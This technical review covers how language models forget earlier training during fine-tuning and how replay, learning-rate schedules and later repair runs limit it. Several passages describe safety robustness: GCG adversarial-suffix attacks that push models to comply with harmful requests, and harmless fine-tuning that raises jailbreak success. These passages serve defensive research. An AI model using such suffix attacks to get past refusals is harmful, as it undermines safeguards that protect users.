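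Even with SafeBeam, the earliest start wasn't always best. The researchers attacked each model with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, models whose interventions began at 20% or 60% were much more resistant than models with interventions from the start or none at all. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference to resistance.

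Early interventions barely increased unnecessary refusals. With ordinary sampling, models that received the interventions early complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

The best time to start correction therefore depends on its purpose. A warning signal that the developer will use during generation benefits from the longest possible training. For safe behaviour under ordinary sampling, a model may do better with some general training first. Neither result supports delaying correction until the end of training.

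### Early training and later forgetting

The results so far mostly describe models soon after training. Many developers fine-tune released models again for their own purposes, and the timing of earlier training can affect how much a model then forgets.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained a model with 135 million weights on web text, trained it on a music dataset, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry, which made it forget some of the music. In some runs they also mixed part of the music data into pretraining.

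In the first experiment, every model trained on music until its loss stopped improving. At that point, the loss on music was almost the same whether or not pretraining had included any. After the later chemistry stage, models with more music in pretraining had forgotten less about music. A test right after the music stage would have missed this benefit.

These models had also seen more music in total, so a second experiment fixed the amount. Every model trained exactly once on the music data, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it in pretraining and the rest in the second stage. Models that saw more of the music data in pretraining did worse on music right after the second stage but retained more after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that the best division lies between the extremes.

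They suggest that early mixing lets the model store the new ability in specialised internal features, which later fine-tuning disturbs less. They also found that early exposure helped a model with 1 billion weights, and that it helped in pipelines where the second stage taught instruction following instead of music. They measured only loss on unseen text, so the results don't show how much early exposure would improve performance on practical tasks.

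A similar trade-off appears in the safety experiments. In Tice and colleagues' study, the late documents had the larger effect immediately after pretraining, but the early ones had a slight advantage after further fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models for one epoch on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. Under ordinary sampling, starts at 20% or 60% were safest before this fine-tuning. Afterwards, the 20% start was safest, followed by the 0% start. Under SafeBeam, the 0% start remained the safest.

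Early training doesn't protect every behaviour, though. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models did worse on the tests of values, but those with early reflections kept their lead. On one set of direct harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry run kept the rate at about 2% for every model. Correction during the new fine-tuning run therefore mattered far more for preserving refusals than how early the model had learned its values.

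## Raising the learning rate on a converged language model

Unlike a mixed run, a separate repair run starts after the learning rate has decayed, often to a tenth of its peak or less, so the developer has to choose a rate again. Keeping the small final rate changes the model little, which protects performance on the new task but may leave most of the damage in place. Raising the rate again, known as re-warming, speeds up the repair but also disturbs settled weights, including those the new task relies on.

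Most of the evidence on raising the learning rate again, or re-warming, comes from continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished language model on another large body of text. These runs use hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than a typical repair, so they are a better guide to how re-warming works than to the best settings for a repair.

### What a higher rate does to settled weights

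Each training step uses the gradient from one batch of examples, which is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. At a minimum the full gradient is zero, but the batch gradients are not, so the weights keep moving at random around the minimum. A model with a single weight *w* shows how far they move. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where *h* measures how steeply the loss curves, and let each batch add random noise $\varepsilon_k$ with variance σ² to the gradient. A plain gradient step is then

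$$w_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_k - \eta\,\varepsilon_k$$

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second pushes it away at random. The two balance when

$$\text{Var}(w) = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h(2-\eta h)}, \qquad \text{average extra loss} = \tfrac12 h\,\text{Var}(w) \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

When ηh is small, the extra loss is approximately proportional to the learning rate, so raising the rate tenfold increases the extra loss about tenfold, even if the training data stay the same.

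In a large model, re-warming goes roughly like this:

1. The developer loads the converged weights, often without the running averages that the Adam optimiser had built up.
2. The rate rises. Gradient noise pushes the weights further from the minimum, and the loss goes up on old and new data alike.
3. While the rate is high, the weights also move faster in the directions that the gradients favour consistently. This movement teaches the model the new data and can erase the old.
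4. The rate falls, the random movement shrinks and the loss drops. The weights may settle near the old minimum or in a different place, depending on how far they moved in step 3.

Resetting Adam also causes a brief disturbance. Adam divides its running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. Near convergence, the gradients from successive batches largely cancel, so this ratio is small and most weights move by much less than the learning rate per step. On the first step after a reset, the averages contain only one batch, so the ratio is *g*/|*g*|, which is 1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, in a direction set by a single batch. Warmup limits the harm because the learning rate is still close to zero then.

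Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, nearly isolated the effect of resetting the optimiser. They trained a model on three portions of one dataset at a constant learning rate and reset the optimiser between portions. The loss jumped sharply each time and recovered immediately, so a reset alone is unlikely to explain a long-lasting rise in loss.

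### Re-warming without changing the data

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, started with Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million weights that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They continued its training on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.00015, 0.0003 or 0.0006, depending on the run, and then decayed to a tenth of that peak. The peak in the original training was 0.0003.

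The loss on the Pile rose quickly at the start of these runs. To test whether the change of text was the cause, the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 billion tokens of the Pile itself, and the loss still rose.

Ibrahim and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, repeated this control with their own model of 405 million weights. It had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile while the learning rate decayed from 0.0003 to 0.00003. The table shows how far the Pile loss rose above its starting value after re-warming.

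| Peak rate | Training continued on the Pile | Training switched to SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The loss is an average of −log *p*, so a rise of 0.10 means the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by about 10%, and a rise of 0.35 means it fell by about 30%. Re-warming alone produced 29% of the total rise at the lower peak and 44% at the higher one. Changing the text added 0.25 at both peaks. A model that kept its learning rate at 0.00003 and continued training on the Pile showed no such rise.

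Ibrahim and colleagues report that the re-warmed models didn't recover quickly, even on the same data. But their published curves cover only the first 100 billion tokens of a schedule designed for 300 billion. At that point, the learning rate given by the schedule's formula was still about 0.00023, more than three quarters of its peak. Gradient noise would keep the loss high at that rate, so the slow recovery isn't evidence of permanent damage.

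Gupta and colleagues concluded from their shorter control that models did not appear able to recover, but they also found a sign that the weights had not moved far. As the learning rate rose and fell, the losses on the Pile and SlimPajama were linearly related. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model climbed out of a minimum and then returned towards the same one. When the model trained on SlimPajama instead, the two losses were not linearly related, which is consistent with the weights moving to a different region.

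When the training data change, some forgetting remains after the learning rate comes back down. Ibrahim and colleagues' smaller model finished the full SlimPajama run with a Pile loss below its peak but still 0.27 above its starting value. In a model with 10 billion weights, the lasting increase was 0.23. When the smaller model trained on 200 billion tokens of German instead, its Pile loss ended 1.39 higher.

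A higher loss on old text doesn't always mean a less capable model. The larger model's average score on 13 English benchmark measures rose from 43.45% to 47.53% after the SlimPajama run, presumably because it learned more from the new text than it lost. But the smaller model's average English score fell from 33.95% to 29.20% after the German run.

### Choosing the peak and the warmup

Both teams found that a higher peak learning rate gave a lower loss on the new text and a higher loss on the old. In a repair run, the corrective data replace the new text. A higher peak should therefore restore the lost behaviour faster, but also make the model more likely to get worse at the fine-tuned task unless the developer keeps some of that task's data in the run.

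Ibrahim and colleagues also trained one model at a constant rate of 0.00003 and another whose rate rose to 0.0003 and stayed there. The model at 0.00003 forgot the least. It learned the least German, but it learned more from SlimPajama than the model at 0.0003 did. Models whose rate was re-warmed and then decayed learned both datasets best. A high rate therefore helps mainly when the run is long enough to bring it back down.

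In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the constant rate gave the lowest SlimPajama loss for the first 100 billion tokens, before the re-warmed models overtook it. They recommend keeping the rate constant and stopping early to adapt a model with less compute while retaining most of its performance on the old data. The early comparison was somewhat unfair to re-warming, because the learning rate in those runs didn't finish decaying until 240 billion tokens. A shorter schedule with a complete decay might have done better.

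*Thomson* tried several peak learning rates in short pilot runs and chose the one with the lowest stable training loss for its continued pretraining. It reduced the rate linearly over the last 20% of the full run. This method takes little compute and finds a rate at which the model learns well, but a developer who wants to protect old behaviour would also need to measure that behaviour during the pilots.

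The best peak learning rate can also be as high as the original one. Researchers tested this by updating CLIP models, which match images with captions, as web data from later years arrived. The first run had a peak of 0.00025. Later runs with the same peak reached 24.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Accuracy fell to 19.0% at 0.0001 and 16.3% at 0.00005. Doubling the original peak reduced it to 10.1%, and at 0.001 the training crashed. These runs replayed all the earlier data, which probably made a high rate less harmful than it would be with new data alone.

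The length of the warmup matters much less than the peak learning rate. Gupta et al. and Ibrahim et al. tried warmups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the run. Without any warmup, the loss spiked in the first steps, but after 50 billion tokens all the models had similar losses on both old and new text. In the CLIP experiments, omitting the warmup from later runs raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 47.6% to 48.9%, although the largest of those runs still needed a short warmup to keep training stable.

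A short repair may not have the time that a 50-billion-token run has to recover from a bad start. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) examines the early part of fine-tuning in speech recognition models, where the error rate can rise sharply in the first steps. The effect of a warmup over 2% of training on this early damage depended on the model and the learning rate, so developers can't assume that warmup is irrelevant to a run of a few hundred steps.

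### A formula for the loss as the rate changes

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, found a formula that describes the loss at every step of a pretraining run, including steps where the rate rises again. Annealing is another word for decay. The loss after *s* steps is

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

$$S_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{s}\eta_j, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{j=1}^{s}\frac{1-\lambda^{s-j+1}}{1-\lambda}\,(\eta_{j-1}-\eta_j)$$

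$S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates so far and stands roughly for the total amount of movement in the weights. As it grows, the loss falls, but more and more slowly. $S_2$ measures how far the rate has decayed. It grows when the rate falls and shrinks when the rate rises, so re-warming increases the loss. The researchers fit $L_0$, *A*, *C* and α to measured losses and set λ to 0.999. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight on the corrective loss.)

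The formula agrees with the one-weight example. If λ were zero, $S_2$ would be the starting rate minus the current one, and the extra loss would be proportional to the current rate. With λ at 0.999, each change in the rate takes effect gradually over about a thousand steps, and its contribution to $S_2$ is eventually multiplied by a thousand. Tissue and colleagues added this delay because the measured loss kept moving in its old direction for a while after the rate changed direction. They don't know the cause, although changing one of Adam's averaging settings made no difference.

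They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million weights, one with a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate. The formula predicted the losses in 60,000-step runs with other schedules to within about 0.2% on average. One of those schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither of the original runs had done.

Suppose a short repair run lasts 10,000 steps, and the learning rate rises linearly from 0.00003 to a peak, then falls linearly back to 0.00003. The average rate is halfway between the lowest and the highest, however long the rise takes.

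| Peak rate | Warmup | Summed rate over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 (constant) | none | 0.30 |
| 0.0003 | 1% of steps | 1.65 |
| 0.0003 | 10% of steps | 1.65 |
| 0.001 | 1% or 10% of steps | 5.15 |

The warmup length has no effect on $S_1$ and almost none on the final $S_2$. With the fitted *C* of 0.411, the annealing term differs by only about 0.001 at the end between the two runs that peak at 0.0003. Raising the peak from 0.0003 to 0.001 matters far more. It roughly triples the summed rate, but it also leaves the weights less settled, because the last part of the fall in the learning rate has not yet taken full effect. About 0.01 of the rise in loss remains at the end with the lower peak and 0.04 with the higher one.

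The same constants give a predicted loss increase of 0.11 when the learning rate is raised from 0.00003 to 0.0003, which eventually changes $S_2$ by −0.27, and an increase of 0.23 when it is raised to 0.0006. Ibrahim and colleagues measured increases of 0.10 and 0.20 in the same-data control. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the constants come from a different model and dataset, but it supports the view that the higher learning rate caused the rise in loss there.

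Tissue and colleagues cite the two continued-pretraining studies as evidence that re-warming raises the loss much more than changing the data does. Ibrahim and colleagues' results contradict this, since re-warming to the original peak raised the loss by 0.10 and switching to SlimPajama raised it by another 0.25.

A later version of the formula treats the change of data separately. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, trained models with between 106 million and 1.7 billion weights on general web text and then on a more specialised collection. They added this term to the loss:

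$$\Delta L = B\left(1 - (1 + E\,S_1')^{-\beta}\right)$$

Here $S_1'$ is the sum of the learning rates since the switch, and *B*, *E* and β are fitted constants. The term starts at zero and levels off as training continues. It raises the loss on the old text and, with different constants, lowers it on the new text. Replaying old text shrinks this term, but in the formula it does not reduce the noise from a higher rate.

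Wang and colleagues also switched datasets at different points in a run with a constant learning rate. The ΔL curves overlapped, so models trained longer before the switch adapted to the new data just as readily. This is evidence that long training does not by itself make a model hard to change. In these experiments, the learning rate after the switch mattered more than how long the model had trained before it.

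That result fits the learning-rate explanation for why late weight decay has a weaker effect in image classifiers. However, the language model experiments measured only average loss, and two models with the same loss can behave differently.

According to the formula, if the original training was short or the two datasets are similar, the old loss rises at first and can later fall below its starting value. If the original training was thorough and the datasets differ a lot, the old loss will not return to its starting value, however long training on the new data continues.

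### Schedules that avoid re-warming

A developer can avoid the problem by continuing from a model whose rate never fully decayed. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed what they call infinite learning rate schedules, which have four phases:

1. The rate warms up once, at the very beginning.
2. It falls to a moderate constant value.
3. It stays there for as long as training continues, including on new datasets.
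4. When the developer wants a finished model, the rate falls quickly to its minimum.

In the last phase the rate follows

$$\eta = \eta_{\text{const}}\left(\frac{\eta_{\min}}{\eta_{\text{const}}}\right)^{p}$$

where *p* runs from 0 to 1. The developer saves one copy of the model before this phase and another after it. The second copy is for users, and the first is the starting point for later training.

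In a single run on 300 billion tokens, these schedules reached about the same final loss as the usual gradual decay. They also caused almost no forgetting across three successive datasets of 100 billion tokens each, apart from the brief jumps after optimiser resets. But the three datasets were random portions of SlimPajama, so the data did not really change. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a long constant phase could do worse over more tokens or when the data does change.

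*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) provides part of the missing test. Its language model had 570 million weights and trained on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, computer code and German, in that order. The infinite schedule outperformed repeated re-warming and decay on standard language benchmarks. It also did better in image models trained on photographs of objects, then scenes, then satellite images.

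In the CLIP experiments, the jumps in loss from re-warming may have done little lasting damage. A schedule with a constant learning rate and a short final decay removed the jumps and raised accuracy, but it used more compute and also raised the accuracy of models trained from scratch. With this schedule, the gap between updated models and models trained from scratch grew on two datasets and shrank on one.

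Large developers have also started from undecayed models. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the AI company DeepSeek trained an undecayed checkpoint of its DeepSeek-V2 model on another 6 trillion tokens to improve its coding. With 30% replay, the model kept most of its natural-language ability.

Decaying the learning rate less in the original training may also make a model easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues compared models whose rates had decayed by different amounts, and those with less decay reached a lower loss on the new text, whether the second run continued at the final rate or re-warmed first. If the old text matters more to the developer, however, more decay in the original training and a lower peak rate in the second run are better by their formula.

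Gupta and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They continued training from earlier checkpoints of Pythia, where the learning rate was higher, and the results were worse on both the Pile and SlimPajama. But the earlier checkpoints had also had less training, so the test doesn't show whether a model with the same amount of training and less learning-rate decay would have adapted better.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues made that comparison more directly in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, using either a constant learning rate after warmup or one of several decay schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on the same instruction data, trying a wide range of learning rates and keeping the best. The table compares the constant-rate models with the best decay schedule on each measure.

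| Model size | Loss after pretraining | Average score after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.127 higher | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The models trained without learning rate decay performed worse before fine-tuning and better after it. The gain was small for the smaller model, but the same pattern appeared when Yano and colleagues added an intermediate training stage. In that experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher after fine-tuning when the rate was also held constant in the intermediate stage than when it decayed there. They found that decay left models in sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more, and they suggest that this makes the models harder to adapt. They didn't measure forgetting.

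A model that needs no further training has a higher loss if the final learning-rate decay is skipped. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which covers models that generate text by gradually correcting a corrupted sequence, adding a final decay consistently lowered the loss by about 2.45%. Developers who use schedules with a separate final decay therefore keep copies of the model from both before and after it.

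The same approach could work for fine-tuning. A developer who expects to correct a model could save a copy before the learning rate decays, train that copy on the corrective data, and then decay the rate once. Someone who has only the finished model must either accept slow changes at a low rate or raise the rate again and leave enough steps for a full decay.

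## Replaying old data within the fine-tuning run

A developer who replays old data during fine-tuning may not need a separate repair run, for which the learning rate is hard to choose. But replay adds computation, and many developers don't have the old data. Replaying a poor substitute for it can cause more forgetting than using no replay.

### Old data that the model writes itself

Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text. They then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, repeating these until the loss on unseen mathematics stopped improving. At every step they added a corrective loss on old text, weighted ten times as heavily as the loss on the new text (λ = 10).

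Some runs replayed real pretraining text. Others replayed text from the model itself, which the researchers produced like this:

1. They froze a copy of the pretrained model.
2. They gave the copy a single marker that identified its training corpus, with no prompt or example.
3. They sampled one token after another from the copy's own probabilities until the text reached a fixed length.

Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate the distribution of its training text, so these samples can stand in for the original data. In the experiment, they worked as well as the real text. With either sampled or real text, a KL penalty gave the least forgetting, and the ordinary next-token loss was only slightly worse. Without replay, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot more of the old text. With LoRA, which developers sometimes choose to limit forgetting, it learned less mathematics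 and forgot more.

A smaller model, with 2 million weights, learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse them, sort their digits and add them modulo 1000, in that order. Without replay, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When the researchers used a frozen copy of the model to generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new task, the model forgot nothing. Neither experiment tested repairing a model afterwards, so they show that replay during the run works, but not that it works better than a later repair.

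### Why the choice of loss matters

On text that the reference model generated, the next-token loss has the same average gradient as the KL penalty, but its gradient is noisier, and a λ of 10 multiplies that noise by ten. Marek and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the next-token loss on this text to the noise together with small batches.

If the text comes from another source, even the averages differ, because the next-token loss trains the model to imitate that source, while the KL penalty still only keeps the model close to its old predictions.

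Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model that follows instructions, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they tried two replacements to replay. They used text from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, another open model, and text that Llama itself generated from only the marker that begins a document. Although Llama had learned to hold conversations since its pretraining, it produced text much like pretraining data, including the opening of a paper on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

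With the KL penalty, both replacements almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the next-token loss, the OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay. The researchers suggest that the model was learning two new distributions, Verilog and OLMo's text. The KL penalty is therefore the better choice for a developer who has only substitute data. The tests didn't cover instruction following or refusals, which Llama learned from conversations after pretraining, and replaying text that resembles web pages may protect these behaviors less well.

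### When the model has no room left

Replay can preserve the old predictions only if the model has enough capacity to store the new ones as well. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights stores about 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

They pretrained models of this size on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, and λ determined the tradeoff between the two.

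In a second experiment, every model had the same target loss on Spanish. With a weak penalty, all the models reached it but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models still hadn't reached it after 100 epochs. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. In similar tests with mathematics, though, replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.

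This limit could affect real products, because developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, up to 60,000 tokens per weight, to keep running costs low. It should also apply to a repair after fine-tuning, because a model that can't hold both languages has to lose some Spanish to relearn English. But the evidence comes from very small models, most with no more than 46 million weights, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and loss without measuring it directly.

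### Replay at a high learning rate

The second limit Marek and colleagues found is the learning rate. They trained models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at different rates to the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without improving the model.

Replay made a high learning rate usable. The researchers put English and Spanish text in the same batch and computed one next-token loss on all of it. Models trained this way reached the Spanish target much sooner and avoided most of the forgetting that a high learning rate otherwise causes. Replay presumably can't prevent the temporary rise in loss from re-warming, since that rise occurs even when the data stay the same, but it counteracts the lasting drift towards the new data.

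### How old data can help the new task

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang found that replaying old data can improve performance on the new task. Developers normally replay old data to protect old behaviour, and expect performance on the new task to suffer slightly.

The models had 150 million weights each and trained on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from the new task, which was mathematics, code or instruction following, and these were repeated many times. The rest was general web text. The comparison model trained on all the web text first and then on the new data, with a tuned learning rate and number of repetitions. For the other models, the second stage mixed fresh web text with the new data.

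The researchers converted each improvement in loss into an amount of data. They fitted a curve, $L(D) = aD^b + c$, to the losses of models trained on different amounts *D* of new-task data, and used it to calculate how much more of that data the model without replay would need to match the model with replay. They did this for both ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts the learning-rate schedule and resets the optimiser, and mid-training, which puts the new data at the end of a single schedule.

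| New task | Data saved by replay in fine-tuning | Data saved by replay in mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87 times | 2.06 times |
| Mathematics | 1.49 times | 1.85 times |
| Computer code | 1.09 times | 1.53 times |

(These are the figures in the paper's text. A caption assigns the 1.87 and 2.06 to mathematics.)

Restarting the learning-rate schedule reduced data efficiency more than leaving out replay did. Even without replay, mid-training was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning on the new data. Kotha and Liang think this is because mid-training avoids both resetting the optimiser and re-warming the learning rate, and they urge developers to release copies of their models from before the final decay.

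They offer two tentative explanations for the benefit of replay. The first concerns a spike in the loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning. Adding old text makes the change of data less abrupt, which may reduce the spike, and lengthens fine-tuning, which leaves more time to recover. But the spike may not be harmful in itself, since higher learning rates made it larger but still lowered the final loss.

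The second explanation is overfitting. Kotha and Liang illustrate it with a linear model that has 400 weights and learns a new task close to its old one. With fewer than 400 noisy examples of the new task, the model fits the noise and can do worse than random guessing. Adding old examples reduces this error, and penalizing large weights reduces it more. In the language models, however, weight decay, the usual equivalent of that penalty, made little difference.

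If either explanation is right, a repair after fine-tuning wouldn't give the same benefit, because the model would already have gone through the spike or fitted the noise. Kotha and Liang didn't test such a repair.

Replay also helped larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from a limited set of human demonstrations, replaying general instruction data improved its accuracy of 32.86% by up to 4.5%, a bigger gain than from replaying demonstrations of a different web task. When an 8B model learned Basque, replaying English web text improved its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. The replay runs kept all the new data and added the old, so they trained for more steps than the runs without replay.

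Replay helped most when the new kind of data was rare in pretraining. When the small models had already seen three quarters of the code data during pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. For mathematics and instruction following, replay alone achieved only 67% and 46%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain possible when some new-task data also went into pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise reports that early exposure to specialised data kept its advantage at every level of replay tested.

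### Mixed results with general data

General instruction data are easy to obtain but don't reliably prevent forgetting. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 benchmarks to measure how models change after further training. They trained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on legal or medical data mixed with general instructions.

They then replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3, a public collection, in models of 8 to 14 billion weights. These models gave more complete answers and kept to output formats better than with the legal mixture, but they were worse at refusing unsafe requests and slightly worse at following instructions. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

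This is consistent with Marek and colleagues' findings, because Tülu 3 is not the models' own earlier data. It is closer to the OLMo text in the Verilog test, which increased forgetting under the next-token loss. But *CapTrack* shows how much forgetting a few knowledge tests can miss. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher than before on one standard knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual tasks.

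The same study contains some evidence for correction after training. Supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture lowered the Llama models' instruction-following scores by 13.5% on average. A later DPO stage reduced the deficit to 1.7%. The DPO stage changed the objective as well as the data, so it can't be compared directly with replay.

### Self-generated data for safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In one run reported in *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on a jailbreak test rose from 10.5% to 22.9% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

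To prevent this, they had each model write safety-related requests and answer them. They removed requests that were repetitive, irrelevant or badly formed, then checked the answers with a separate safety classifier and revised the harmful ones. The resulting examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. For comparison, other runs used the same share of data from two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on four safety tests, averaged over five harmless fine-tuning tasks.

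| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Only the self-generated data helped all four models. BeaverTails made three of them much worse. OLMo 2 is the only model whose original safety data are public, and replaying them gave 0.60%, about the same as the self-generated data.

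Accuracy on the new task usually fell by less than one percentage point, but Mistral's fell further. Its score dropped from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of pronoun resolution and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

Replay in the strict sense did little to make Llama 3 safer. Replaying the model's unrevised answers lowered the harmful rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%, and leaving out the harmful answers lowered it to 4.99%. Revising the answers lowered it to 0.58%. Most of the gain therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously answered, which goes beyond preserving its old behaviour. OLMo 2 was already safer, and its unrevised answers worked almost as well as the revised ones.

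Raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% did not improve the models' safety further. For Llama 3 trained on school mathematics, the harmful rate on the jailbreak test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra text introduced noise and blurred the model's safety boundaries. Revised answers may also have run short. The researchers drew half of the safety examples from revised answers where possible, but typically fewer than 10% of the generated answers needed revision.

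### When replay should begin

A fixed share of old data may be too much at the start of a run, when the model has forgotten nothing, and too little later. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the share change with the model's losses. At each step they score a pool of new and old examples:

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = \ell_\theta(x) - \ell_{\text{spec}}(x), \qquad s_{\text{old}}(x) = \ell_\theta(x) - \ell_0(x)$$

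Here $\ell_\theta$ is the current model's loss on example *x*, $\ell_{\text{spec}}$ is the loss of a specialist copy trained only on the new data, and $\ell_0$ is the loss of the original model. A new example scores high when the model still has much to learn from it, and an old one scores high when the model has forgotten it. The highest-scoring examples form the next batch.

At the first step every old example scored zero, so the model trained almost entirely on new data. The share of old data then grew as forgetting appeared, reaching 19% to 32% towards the end of the runs. With this flexible method, a model with 12 billion weights learned legal text as well as it did with a fixed 10% share of old data, and its loss on general text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for the fixed share. When the average share of old data was the same, the flexible method also caused less forgetting than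 a fixed one. It requires a specialist model and extra computation to score the examples.

These results suggest that early replay matters little as long as replay begins once forgetting appears. Ma and colleagues similarly found that replay late in a run preserved almost as many old answers as replay spread evenly through it.

### A small share of replay compared with a short repair

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tested both replay and later repair on the same kind of damage. Sheikh trained a LoRA adapter for a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on 579 of the model's own solutions to mathematics problems, repeating each about eight times. When made to reason before answering, the model solved 95.4% of the test problems.

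Sheikh then trained the same adapter for 20 more updates at three times the learning rate, either on everyday instructions or on puzzles with answers but no reasoning. In the replay runs, 2 of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25%) were the model's earlier solutions. In the repair runs, the model finished training on the instructions or puzzles, then trained on correct solutions to other mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on the test problems, with the number of corrective examples in brackets.

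| Later training | No correction | Replay during (40) | Repair after (32) | Repair after (64) | Repair after (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 59.3% | 91.5% | 84.7% | 90.3% | 93.9% |
| Bare answers | 22.5% | 55.8% | 51.0% | 79.5% | 92.8% |

Replay reduced the loss of accuracy from 36.1 points to 3.8 after fine-tuning on the instructions, but only from 72.9 to 39.6 after fine-tuning on the puzzles. The puzzles' effect was probably harder to counteract because they directly reward answering without reasoning. In a gentler run on instructions, with 60 updates at the original learning rate, the same share of replay removed nearly all the loss.

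Per example, replay and repair were about equally effective. Replay did slightly better for models trained on the instructions, and a repair with 64 examples did much better than replay for models trained on the puzzles. The comparison is rough because the repair used different solutions, a lower learning rate and a fresh optimiser. The scores also cover only mathematics, so they don't measure how much the repaired models kept of what they had learned from the instructions or puzzles.

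Repair took so little training because the model had not lost its mathematical ability. Training on 640 reasoning examples with almost no mathematics restored accuracy to 94.0% and 92.3%. The damage also depended on how the model first learned to reason. A model trained for the same number of updates on 4,480 different solutions, seeing each once, lost no accuracy in either kind of later training, even without replay.

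## An office assistant that lost and regained instruction following

Thinking Machines used both replay and a later repair on the office assistant whose instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights that its developers had already trained to follow instructions and reason, partly through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on internal company documents, then tested it on questions about those documents and on IFEval, a public test of how well a model follows explicit instructions, such as to use a particular format.

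| Model | Document questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed model after a distillation phase | 41% | 83% |

The original model had never seen the documents, so its 18% knowledge score came from guessing. Training on documents alone raised the knowledge score by 25 points but lowered the instruction-following score by 40. Mixing in chat data reduced that drop to 6 points, but the model learned less about the documents. Both scores rose during the later distillation phase, even though it used no documents.

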